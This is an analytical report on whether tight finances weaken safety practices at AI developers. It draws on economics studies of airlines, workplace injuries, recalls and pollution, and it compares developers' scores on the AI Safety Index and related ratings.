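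Fazzari and colleagues studied 422 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984, measuring each company's investment opportunities by its stock market value relative to its assets. An extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents of extra investment at companies that paid almost no dividends, compared with about 23 cents at companies that paid high dividends. The researchers reasoned that the low-dividend companies were keeping their cash because outside money was too expensive.

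Kaplan and Zingales (1997), in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, read the annual reports and managers' explanations for the 49 companies with the lowest dividends. They concluded that in about 85% of the company-years, the company could have invested more. Investment followed cash flow most closely at the companies that looked least constrained, the opposite of what the earlier study assumed. One possible reason is that when a company's product sells well, its cash flow rises, but it may invest more because its prospects have improved.

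Fazzari and colleagues replied in 2000 that Kaplan and Zingales had mostly identified companies in financial distress, which is a narrower condition. They also argued that a company may build up cash because it expects trouble raising money later. That objection matters for Anthropic, which has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Some of its cash may be protection against a year when investors won't provide more.

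Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2016), in *Do Measures of Financial Constraints Measure Financial Constraints?*, tested five popular ways of identifying constrained companies: whether a company pays dividends, whether it has a credit rating, and three indices built from accounting data. One of their tests used increases in state corporate taxes. Companies can deduct interest from taxable profit, so a higher tax rate makes borrowing more attractive, but a constrained company should struggle to borrow more. Listed companies classed as constrained by these measures did borrow more, about as readily as the others. Many also paid out money to shareholders after selling new shares, which is odd for a company short of cash.

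The study did find signs of real financial constraint among private companies, especially small ones, and among listed companies with poor credit ratings. OpenAI is private and unrated, but it's vastly larger than the private companies in the study, so the finding is weak evidence about it. The higher price OpenAI pays to borrow is better evidence because it's specific to OpenAI.

None of these measures works well on AI developers in 2026. Alphabet looks completely unconstrained when judged by how closely investment follows cash flow, since its capital spending more than doubled while its cash from operations fell by 13%. But SpaceX would have passed the same test early in the year, when it kept building data centres even though its cash was running down quickly. During an investment boom, companies spend more than their cash flow for as long as somebody will fund them, so a constraint may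 show only when that funding stops.

Reading each company's record, as Kaplan and Zingales did, is slower but suits a group of five. The most useful evidence is what happened when a developer tried to raise money. A developer that got what it asked for on good terms was probably not constrained at the time, however large its losses. One that had to ask for less may have been constrained, and the evidence for this is much stronger if it then cancelled plans it still thought were worthwhile.

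### Money and computing that link the groups

These companies also pay one another, which complicates any measure of which ones are short of money. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business, so some of what Google invests comes back as sales. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, a separate company borrowed money to buy some of Google's computer chips, leases them to Anthropic, and has about $35 billion of debt. Broadcom, a chip company, has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt.

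Amazon's position is similar. Fortune reported that the roughly $8 billion Amazon had invested in Anthropic since 2023 was worth about $74 billion on paper by April 2026. That month Anthropic committed to buying more than $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over ten years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic.

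The link with xAI complicates the comparison most. Anthropic's contract to rent computing from SpaceX runs to May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At the full rate, Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter, which is about half of the third-quarter revenue of SpaceX's AI segment. If Anthropic left, the segment would probably make large losses again.

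If investors lost confidence in Anthropic, the damage could reach companies in both groups within months. SpaceX could lose half of its AI revenue, and Alphabet could lose a major cloud customer while its stake in Anthropic fell in value.

A developer with ample money can still be short of computing. SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), describes Anthropic renting capacity across two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. So xAI's owner had enough computing to rent some to a rival, even while its AI segment was losing billions. Anthropic had plenty of cash but was paying a premium for computing at short notice. If a lack of resources did cause Anthropic to rush a safety test in those months, the shortage was more likely to be of computing than of money.

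### Which developers were constrained, and when

The table below uses three labels. An unconstrained developer, or its parent, could pay for its plans or easily raise the rest of the money. A dependent developer needed investors' money and seems to have been getting it. A constrained developer could not raise what it wanted on acceptable terms. "Probably" or "possibly" marks a judgement based on incomplete evidence. Most entries describe the whole company, so those for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division don't show whether the parent's cash reached the laboratory.

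| Developer | Period | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division | 2023 to 2026 | Unconstrained | Very profitable parents, whose recent cash deficits were small for their size |
| OpenAI | 2023 to August 2026 | Dependent | Large losses, but little trouble raising money |
| OpenAI | From September 2026 | Probably constrained | Cut its fundraising target by a third and still had not closed the round in December |
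| Anthropic | 2023 to 2025 | Dependent | Relied on money from Amazon, Google and other investors |
| Anthropic | 2026 | Unconstrained | Over $90 billion from investors by May, then a record listing |
| xAI | 2023 to January 2026 | Dependent, possibly constrained in 2025 | Losses and data-centre spending far above revenue |
| xAI within SpaceX | February to May 2026 | Possibly constrained | SpaceX's cash was falling quickly |
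| xAI within SpaceX | From June 2026 | Unconstrained for now | $75 billion from the listing, but rapidly rising spending |

The entry for OpenAI before September 2026 does not class it as short of money. Its losses were large, but Landymore noted that it had usually raised more than it aimed for since releasing ChatGPT in late 2022. It is easier to argue that OpenAI was constrained before 2019, when it was a nonprofit funded by donations.

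The two doubtful entries for xAI could be classified either way. The AI segment's capital spending in 2025 was about four times its revenue, so it depended heavily on financing. But it kept building, and did so faster after SpaceX bought it, even as SpaceX's cash ran down. A company that keeps increasing its investment with little cash left is heading for a liquidity problem, but it may not yet have had to give up anything it wanted.

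Anthropic's change in finances is the best documented, because its prospectus covers the periods before and after it. Its operations used $1.5 billion of cash in the first half of 2025 and produced $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The start of 2026 is only an approximate boundary, since revenue and investors' enthusiasm had been growing for some time. Anthropic also went from depending on investors to having plenty of cash, which is a weaker test of the hypothesis than a move out of real hardship.

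OpenAI is the only developer in the table that is now probably constrained after a long period of easy fundraising. The cause was partly external, since Landymore described a general fall in AI companies' share prices and fears of new regulation. But Anthropic completed its listing during the same downturn, so investors were also judging OpenAI in particular. The change happened only about three months ago, so there are few releases from before and after it to compare.

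## What studies of other industries found when they isolated money

Five AI developers, one of them probably short of money for about three months, are too few to show much. Economists who study airlines, factories and mines have had far more data, including thousands of workplaces and decades of accident records. Most found that companies take less care when money is tight, but the effect is usually modest, and a company can also become more dangerous during a boom, while it is getting richer.

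### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) with its accidents in the following year. An accident meant a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft, so airlines could hardly hide one. Because accidents cost money, comparing them with the same year's margin could have made low profits look like a cause of accidents when they were a result.

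Rose modeled an airline's expected accidents as its departures multiplied by a risk per departure, which could vary with the airline's margin, its experience, the length of its flights, where it flew, and the year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a typical difference within the sample) was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

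Good management might make an airline both more profitable and less likely to crash. Rose therefore also compared each airline only with its own average over the period. The link between profit and safety became stronger, so permanent differences in management can't explain it. The study's main weakness is that no outside event decided which airlines had a bad year, so a change of management could still explain the link.

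The link between profits and safety was clearest at the smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest ones, although the estimates were too imprecise to prove that size made a difference. In data on less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986, one extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but at large airlines higher profits went with more reports. Careful airlines may report more of their incidents, a problem that also affects any count of lapses at AI developers. Rose suggested that large airlines might have had easier access to money, or that regulators might have left them less freedom to cut safety.

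Later research suggests the relationship may not be linear. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident was 7% lower. Accidents were therefore most likely at airlines close to their goal, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they met it. An AI developer about to reach a revenue target might be a greater worry than one that has missed it badly.

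### Cash and workplace injuries

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) described an ideal experiment in which researchers would give extra money to one of two identical companies at random and see whether its injury rate fell relative to the other's. Nobody can run that experiment, but Cohn and Wardlaw found three events that came close.

They also had good records of harm. American employers covered by the safety law must log every injury that needs more than first aid and show the log to inspectors. Cohn and Wardlaw matched these records to the accounts of 2,251 companies, covering 25,380 workplaces from 2002 to 2009.

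Results from ordinary comparisons were mixed. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's debt relative to its assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the next year. But when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, they found no clear relationship between injuries and either cash holdings or cash flow. The three events produced more consistent results. For each event, the researchers matched workplaces whose owners gained or lost money with similar workplaces whose owners did not, and compared the changes in their injury rates.

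| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 law cut the tax on bringing foreign profits home from 35% to 5.25%, once only | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer injuries when cash rose | Less certain when matching workplaces within the same industry |
| Lenders pulled back in 2007 and 2008 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | 11.9% more injuries when cash fell | Injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently |
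| Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s | Oil producers, judged by their non-oil workplaces | 8.4% fewer injuries when cash rose | Only 19 companies |

These percentages are larger than the changes the researchers observed. After the tax cut, for example, the injury rate at affected workplaces fell by about 2.4% relative to the comparison group. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that the tax cut had raised the companies' cash flow by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, and scaled the result up. Scaling up this way assumes that a much bigger windfall would have a proportionately bigger effect.

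None of the three tests would be convincing alone, because a hidden difference between the groups could easily explain one result. But companies exposed to one event were about as likely as others to be exposed to another, so Cohn and Wardlaw treated the tests as independent. Unrelated differences would be less likely to produce the same pattern three times. In the tax and oil tests, injuries also responded more strongly at companies with more debt, as expected if companies cut safety because they were short of money.

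Cohn and Wardlaw discuss contrary evidence from a 2003 study, in which Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the study had a small sample and did not compare each company with itself over time. They also argue that a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. The same could happen at an AI developer if staff complete every test its safety framework requires but spend less time on each.

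Evidence on lenders also counts against Jensen's argument that outside scrutiny disciplines managers. Loan contracts often set financial conditions, and lenders gain the power to intervene when a company breaches them. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workers became less safe after such breaches, apparently because lenders pressed for lower costs. However, scrutiny by lenders who want their money back may differ from scrutiny by shareholders who hope for growth.

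### Recalls and pollution

Workers can sometimes see that a machine is dangerous and demand repairs or higher pay. Customers usually know less about the products they buy, so recalls are a closer parallel to failures of AI models. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. They found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of failing, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls.

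Because companies choose how much to borrow, those with more debt may have differed in other ways that made them vulnerable in a downturn. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A company short of money might put off a recall, which would hide some of the effect. Regulators might also inspect a troubled company more closely and find more defects.

Pollution is useful evidence for a different reason, since most of the people it harms are neither customers nor employees. *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Xu and Kim, 2022) studied toxic chemicals released by listed American companies, using records the US Environmental Protection Agency collected from 1990 to 2014. It measured financial constraint by analysing the language in companies' official filings, and also looked at three events that made money easier to get.

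Xu and Kim studied three events that made it easier for companies to get money. The first was the 2004 tax cut that Cohn and Wardlaw also used. The second was a rise in the value of a company's property, which it could offer as security for a loan. The third was a large flow of savings into mutual funds, which raised the prices of shares the funds held and made it easier for those companies to sell new ones. In their own summary, Xu and Kim say toxic releases fell by between 8% and 18% as a result, with an average of about 14%.

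The companies' savings were small compared with the estimated damage. Xu and Kim estimated that a constrained company cut its spending on pollution control by about $7 million a year. They put the cost to society at $428 million, using an official estimate that each dollar of such spending prevents $60 of harm.

One objection to the property and share-price tests is that both kinds of price rise in good times, when companies may also be replacing old and dirty equipment. But studies of other sources of easier money found the same pattern. Goetz (2018), in *Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility*, studied a change in US monetary policy that helped some parent companies more than others, and found that toxic emissions fell at plants owned by the companies that benefited more. Gong and Wang (2023), in *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance*, found a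 similar fall when American states passed laws that improved companies' access to debt.

A shortage of money seems to matter more where oversight is weaker. Xu and Kim found a larger effect where there was less enforcement and outside monitoring. Companies moved money towards plants in areas with poor air quality, where the penalties for polluting were heavier, and cut back elsewhere. Small polluters, which regulators inspect less, responded much more than large ones. Ng, Wang and Yu (2023) compared companies in 51 countries and found that financially constrained ones were less likely to reduce their carbon emissions. Strict regulation weakened this effect, but government subsidies for green investment did not.

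### When more money came with more injuries

When the price of its metal rises, a mine earns more and can afford better equipment and training. But stopping work for a repair also costs more, because the lost output is worth more. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used swings in world metal prices to see which effect was stronger in American mines.

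Higher prices for mines' output substantially increased injuries and safety violations. But injuries fell when an event gave mines more cash without making production more valuable. Extra cash made the mines safer, although during price booms the incentive to keep producing had a larger effect.

AI developers tend to get money in the circumstances that made mines more dangerous. Investors are most generous when demand for AI is rising, which is also when a developer loses the most sales by holding back a finished model. If a developer raised $50 billion and then had more safety lapses, the money might still have prevented some lapses while the rush to serve new customers caused a larger number.

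Extra cash doesn't always buy anything better, either. *Cash Flow and Investment Project Outcomes* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) examined auctions for oil and gas drilling rights. Companies with more cash spent more, but they didn't get more sites, larger sites or more productive ones. They paid a higher price for each site, especially near the end of the financial year. A richer AI developer could similarly pay higher salaries for the same number of safety researchers, if there are few to hire.

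### Does a parent's wealth reach its divisions?

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division have rich parent companies, but the parent decides how much money each division gets. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used the 1986 collapse in oil prices to study how these decisions change when the parent's main business does badly.

The study covered 26 large companies that produced oil but also owned businesses in other industries. Cheap oil reduced the oil divisions' earnings but should have had little effect on the prospects of a subsidiary in an unrelated industry. If such a subsidiary could get money for any worthwhile project, its investment should have kept pace with its competitors'.

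The oil companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses significantly compared with the median in the same industries. *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (Schnure, 1997) puts the average cut at about 1.5% of the businesses' sales. Most of the decline came in businesses that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. Lamont thought the parent companies had used plentiful cash in 1985 to support weak subsidiaries, then stopped when oil money ran short.

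Schnure, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, objected that most of these companies were not short of money. If a new shortage had forced the cuts, cash flow should have fallen by more than investment did. That happened at only 12 of the 26. Cash flow rose at six companies, including DuPont, where it rose by more than $750 million while total investment fell by $309 million. Seven others cut investment by far more than they lost in cash flow, and one increased investment.

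The companies also held a combined $31.5 billion in cash and securities, more than they spent on all investment that year. More than half bought back their own shares, and average dividends rose. Schnure found only three companies that met the basic criteria for being constrained, and one of those, Chevron, had ample cash and had just borrowed nearly $1 billion. Schnure concluded that most of the companies had probably cut investment because their projects had become less attractive.

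That explanation is convincing for oil wells but less so for the non-oil businesses, which cut back more than others in their industries. Perhaps the parents could have kept funding them but chose not to, because executives wanted to protect dividends or had become less tolerant of weak subsidiaries. If so, a rich parent is less of a guarantee than it seems, since a division can lose its budget long before the parent runs out of cash.

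Other studies also suggest that a company's divisions affect one another's finances. Shin and Stulz (1996), in *An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies*, found that investment in a diversified company's smallest division depended significantly on the cash flow of its other divisions. Matvos and Seru (2011), in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, found that when outside capital markets were under stress, American conglomerates offset some of the disruption by moving resources between their businesses. A parent can therefore protect its AI division if investors lose interest in AI, but it can also expose the division to a slump in advertising.

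These studies of divisions all measured investment, not safety. Cohn and Wardlaw's oil test extends Lamont's idea to injuries, and is the closest of the studies here to the claim that advertising profits make Google DeepMind safer. Workplaces that had nothing to do with oil became safer when rising oil prices increased their owners' income. The evidence is thin, though, because the effect was no longer clear in one of the two statistical models when Cohn and Wardlaw used a narrower definition of an oil producer.

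The comparison with AI is also loose because many of the non-oil businesses were sidelines, whereas Alphabet and Meta have made AI a priority. If advertising revenue fell, they might cut other things first. They could still cut safety testing within the AI budget, particularly if executives saw new models as the way to recover.

This can happen inside a very large company. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision to leave a worn valve in place because of pressure to cut costs.

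### What made these studies possible

The best of these studies used changes in a company's cash that had little to do with how well it was run, such as Congress's cut in the tax on foreign profits, which was unrelated to factory safety. AI developers rarely gain or lose money this way, because investors judge their prospects before funding them. A sharp fall in advertising spending would be the nearest equivalent to the 1986 oil shock, because it would reduce Alphabet's and Meta's income without making their AI models worse. But a recession that caused such a fall would probably also hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving no unaffected group to compare.

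The researchers also needed many companies because the effects were small. Rose analysed roughly 980 accidents, and the main estimate was still slightly less than two standard errors from zero. Earlier airline studies, with shorter records, had found little connection between finances and accidents.

Suppose ample money reduces lapses at AI developers by 10%, which is within the range Cohn and Wardlaw estimated for injuries. If lapses occur independently, and a rich group and a poor group are equally active, each group would need more than 700 lapses before a 10% gap was statistically significant by the usual standard. Even with that many, a study would miss the effect by chance about half the time. A difference-in-differences study would need about twice as many lapses in each group before the change, and the same number again after it. With five developers, a study could detect only a much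 larger effect.

The studies depended just as much on reliable records. Employers had to log injuries even when doing so was embarrassing, and airlines could not easily hide a damaged aircraft. If an AI developer skips an internal test, the public may never know unless the company or an employee discloses it. Late system cards and reworded safety frameworks are easier to count than skipped tests.

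Finally, the researchers could use flights or hours worked to adjust for how much each company did. There is no equally good measure for AI developers, because counts of releases or users don't account for how people use the models. A coding agent with access to a company's servers can do more damage than a chatbot that answers the same number of requests.

### What the findings suggest for AI

The studies make it more likely that tight money weakens safety at AI developers too. Researchers found the pattern across several industries, kinds of harm and sources of money. Most of the estimated effects are modest, and a typical change in a company's finances altered the rate of harm by roughly 7% to 18%. If the effect were similar at AI developers and a poor developer had twice as many lapses as a rich one, most of the gap would probably have other causes.

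AI developers only partly resemble the companies that responded most to a shortage of money. Safety tests are hard for outsiders to monitor, which should make the effect larger, as it was for polluters where enforcement was weak. But the independent developers have raised enormous sums, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines. Regulators may have supervised those airlines more closely, however, so the finding may not apply to a large company that they cannot easily watch.

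Debt is another difference. Both Cohn and Wardlaw and Kini and colleagues found the clearest effects at indebted companies. Independent AI developers have relied mainly on selling shares, and shareholders cannot demand repayment on a fixed date. A developer that replaced shareholders' money with large loans would be more like the companies in these studies.

The effect of extra cash also depends on the kind of precaution. A factory can often use the cash to improve safety directly, by replacing a machine or training its staff. But many of an AI developer's precautions delay a release, and Charles and colleagues' results suggest that money alone may not be enough to make a company wait when business is booming.

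The exact numbers from these models are unreliable for AI developers. OpenAI's leaked operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 was about 135% of its revenue, far outside the normal range for an airline. Rose's main estimate would imply that a company with such a loss has 3.7 times as many accidents as one that breaks even, while Rose's estimate for large airlines would imply about 2% fewer.

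## What safety scorecards show across companies

AI developers have no equivalent of the accident records used in studies of airlines and factories. The closest substitute is a scorecard in which outside experts grade several companies on the same safety practices. The most useful here is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. In the July 2026 edition, the two developers with rich parent companies scored slightly lower on average than the three independent ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if tight money made developers less safe, but leaving out a single company can reverse the result.

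### How the reviewers graded the companies

The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public, including system cards, company policies, news reports and results on standard safety tests. Staff also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, some of them about financial ties to outside testers. They sorted the evidence into six domains containing 37 indicators, each covering one aspect of a company's conduct.

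Seven experts in AI and its governance volunteered as reviewers. Each gave the companies letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

| Company | Overall score | Profitable parent | Answered the survey |
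|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Yes | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No |

Even Anthropic scored only a C+. The fairest comparison starts with the five American-owned companies, because the other four are Chinese (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) or French (Mistral).

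### The group averages

Google DeepMind and Meta average 1.67, compared with 1.86 for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had belonged to SpaceX for about four months by the cutoff date, but it counts as an independent developer here because SpaceX was losing money. Moving it to the other group would increase the independent developers' lead.

That lead of about 0.2 points is much smaller than the differences within each group. Anthropic outscored xAI by 2.01 points, about ten times that lead, although both began as independent developers. Among those with rich parents, Google DeepMind outscored Meta by 0.69 points. Whether a developer has a rich parent accounts for about 2% of the variation among the five scores.

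With groups this small, one company can decide which average is higher. The table below leaves out each developer in turn.

| Developer left out | Parent-backed average | Independent average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| OpenAI | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| xAI | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.32 | 1.86 |
| Meta | 2.01 | 1.86 |

The parent-backed developers score higher in three of the five cases, though only slightly when OpenAI is excluded. A general link between money and safety shouldn't depend on whether a few people happened to leave OpenAI and start Anthropic in 2021, even though there is no good reason to exclude Anthropic or any other company.

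### How easily luck could produce the gap

A permutation test can judge a gap between very small groups. It assumes that having a rich parent makes no difference to a developer's score, so the label "parent-backed" could equally belong to any two of the five developers, which gives ten possible pairs. We calculate the average score of each pair and count how many score at least as high as the actual parent-backed pair.

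Six of the ten pairs reach 1.67. These are all the possible pairs of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, including the real pair, Google DeepMind and Meta. If the label meant nothing, a pair chosen at random would do at least as well as the real pair 60% of the time. Even if Google DeepMind and Meta had placed first and second, that figure could not have fallen below 10%.

The more familiar t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread inside the groups, gives an equally discouraging result. The gap would have to be about 2.7 points, as much as Anthropic's entire score, to be statistically significant. An effect as modest as those economists found in factories and airlines could easily exist without showing up in these scores.

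### Grouping developers by their finances instead

A rich parent company is only a rough guide to whether a developer has enough money. Anthropic had plenty of cash in the first half of 2026, and grouping it with Google DeepMind and Meta gives an average score of 2.00, compared with 1.47 for OpenAI and xAI.

This gap is larger and in the direction the hypothesis predicts. It is still weak evidence, because three of the ten possible pairs of companies average 1.47 or less, and all three include xAI. Anthropic's wealth was also too recent to explain its high score, because it had already scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index, when it still relied on investors to survive.

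### Adding the Chinese and French companies

Including more companies should give a stronger test. Alibaba Cloud counts as parent-backed because it belongs to a large e-commerce group. Across all nine companies, the three parent-backed ones average 1.40 and the other six average 1.21, which again favours the hypothesis. There are 84 ways to choose three companies out of nine, so the probability of the parent-backed companies taking the top three places by chance is just over 1%. The actual result is much less unusual, since 30 of the 84 possible groups, or about 36%, have an average at least as high as the parent-backed group's.

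The change of direction comes mostly from where the companies are based. The five with American owners average 1.78, and the other four average 0.64. One of those four low scorers is in the parent-backed group and three are in the other group, so adding them lowers the other group's average more.

Chinese companies of all sizes publish little about safety. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, including giants such as Alibaba and Tencent and much smaller companies. Only 31 models had a published safety result that the researchers could match to them, and only nine had one by launch day. Some developers may have tested in private. Chinese rules require companies to assess security and file information with regulators, so they may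 feel less need to show the public anything. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers notes on these rules to make the grading fairer, but the notes can't replace evidence that a company never published.

The grouping of some companies is also debatable. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work. If it counted as parent-backed, that group's average would fall to 1.17 and the other group's would rise to 1.36, again reversing the order.

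### Results by domain

If a shortage of money harmed only the expensive precautions, an overall score might not show it. The institute published only letter grades for each domain, so the averages below are based on those letters, converted to numbers using its own scale. It seems to have rounded grades down (Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+, although it is just below the 2.7 for a B-), which would make these averages slightly too low and gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 unreliable.

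| Domain and number of indicators | What the reviewers considered | Parent-backed average | Independent average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws | 1.80 | 1.77 |
| Current harms (9) | Results on safety tests, privacy, serious incidents, military use | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| Safety frameworks (4) | Written policies for identifying and controlling risks | 1.85 | 2.00 |
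| Existential safety (4) | Plans and research for controlling far more capable systems | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Governance and accountability (4) | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Information sharing (10) | Openness about models and incidents, voluntary pledges, lobbying | 2.00 | 2.33 |

The independent developers lead in five of the six domains, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every domain compares the same five companies. Without Anthropic, the parent-backed developers would lead in every domain except existential safety.

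Testing is expensive, so if a shortage of cash matters, the parent-backed group should have its biggest advantage in risk assessment. Its lead there is 0.03 points, well within the rounding error. The institute ranked OpenAI first in this domain for the breadth of its tests and its work with a range of outside testers, although OpenAI was spending more cash than it earned. xAI did fit the hypothesis, as one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its testing.

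None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the reviewers considered. These trials are expensive controlled experiments that test whether access to an AI model makes people better at causing serious harm. Almost none of the companies had arranged a truly independent review of their safety tests, which is also expensive. Alphabet and Meta could have paid for both, so a lack of money can't be the reason they didn't.

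### Two other ratings

Other researchers have rated the same developers using different criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of openness. Many of the indicators have little to do with safety, such as where training data came from and how much energy a model used.

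| Developer | AI Safety Index | Safety frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Transparency (Wan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind (Google for transparency) | 2.01 | 20% | 41 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |
| Parent-backed average | 1.67 | 20.5% | 36 |
| Independent average | 1.86 | 27.7% | 31.7 |
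| Pairs, out of ten, that do at least as well as the parent-backed pair | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The independent developers have better safety frameworks on average, even without Anthropic. The parent-backed developers are more transparent, but would fall behind if xAI were excluded. Each of these gaps could easily be due to chance. All three ratings rank Anthropic first and xAI last, so they are much more consistent for individual companies than for the two groups.

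The two ratings of safety policies are only partly independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on evidence SaferAI had collected, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

Among the other very profitable companies, Microsoft and Amazon scored 18% and Nvidia 16%, so all five rich American corporations fall between 16% and 21%. The start-ups' scores vary much more, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that copied the best feature of every existing policy would score 51%. Writing promises costs little, so the rich companies' low scores probably reflect what they were willing to promise more than what they could afford.

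The widest gap between the groups is in risk governance, which includes decision-making, auditing and board oversight. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 11% and Meta 15%, compared with 49% for Anthropic, 35% for OpenAI and 16% for xAI. Corporate structure may explain some of this gap. A parent company may already have auditors and a board committee that oversee its AI division, even if the division's safety framework doesn't mention them.

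The transparency scores have a different bias. *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Wan et al., Stanford CRFM, 2025) found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose reports the researchers had to compile. Both parent-backed developers, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports, but OpenAI was the only one of the three independent developers to do so. The researchers compiled the reports for Anthropic and xAI. The parent-backed developers' narrow lead in transparency may therefore come from their willingness to submit a report.

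Small companies can also be very open. IBM scored 95, but next came Writer and AI21 Labs, much smaller companies that sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. That motive would apply to both rich and poor companies.

### What a high score means

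All three ratings depend heavily on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are true. This seriously weakens the ratings as a test of the hypothesis, because in Maksimovic and Titman's theory, a company that might not survive cuts quality where customers can't see it. An AI developer in that position could shorten its internal tests while keeping a polished safety framework on its website, and its score would hardly change. It might even take more care over the documents if it needed to impress investors.

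The hypothesis is also about lapses, whereas a scorecard mostly measures standing arrangements, such as the promises in a safety framework.

The nine companies' scores differ more by whether they replied to the survey than by their finances. The five that replied average 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't. Replying probably helped a little, because it let companies describe practices they hadn't published and because taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Most of the gap must have other causes, since one indicator among 37 can't move a score that far. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. xAI replied for earlier editions but not for this one, which may have lowered the independent companies' average slightly.

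The criteria also reflect the views of an organisation that campaigns on AI. Another indicator for information sharing is whether a company endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe. Reviewers assessed each company's stance on safety laws, and criticised Google DeepMind because Google was "largely uncooperative on policy". Military work can lower a grade too, although eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that such work alone doesn't show a model is unsafe. Someone who disagreed with the institute about regulation would grade some of these companies differently.

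These choices could bias the comparison against parent-backed developers. A large corporation has more businesses that regulation might affect, and so more reason to lobby against it. It can also lose marks for harm that has little to do with its AI models. Reviewers criticized Meta over a $375 million jury finding on children's safety, which probably concerned its social networks. Anthropic has no older business that could lower its grade this way.

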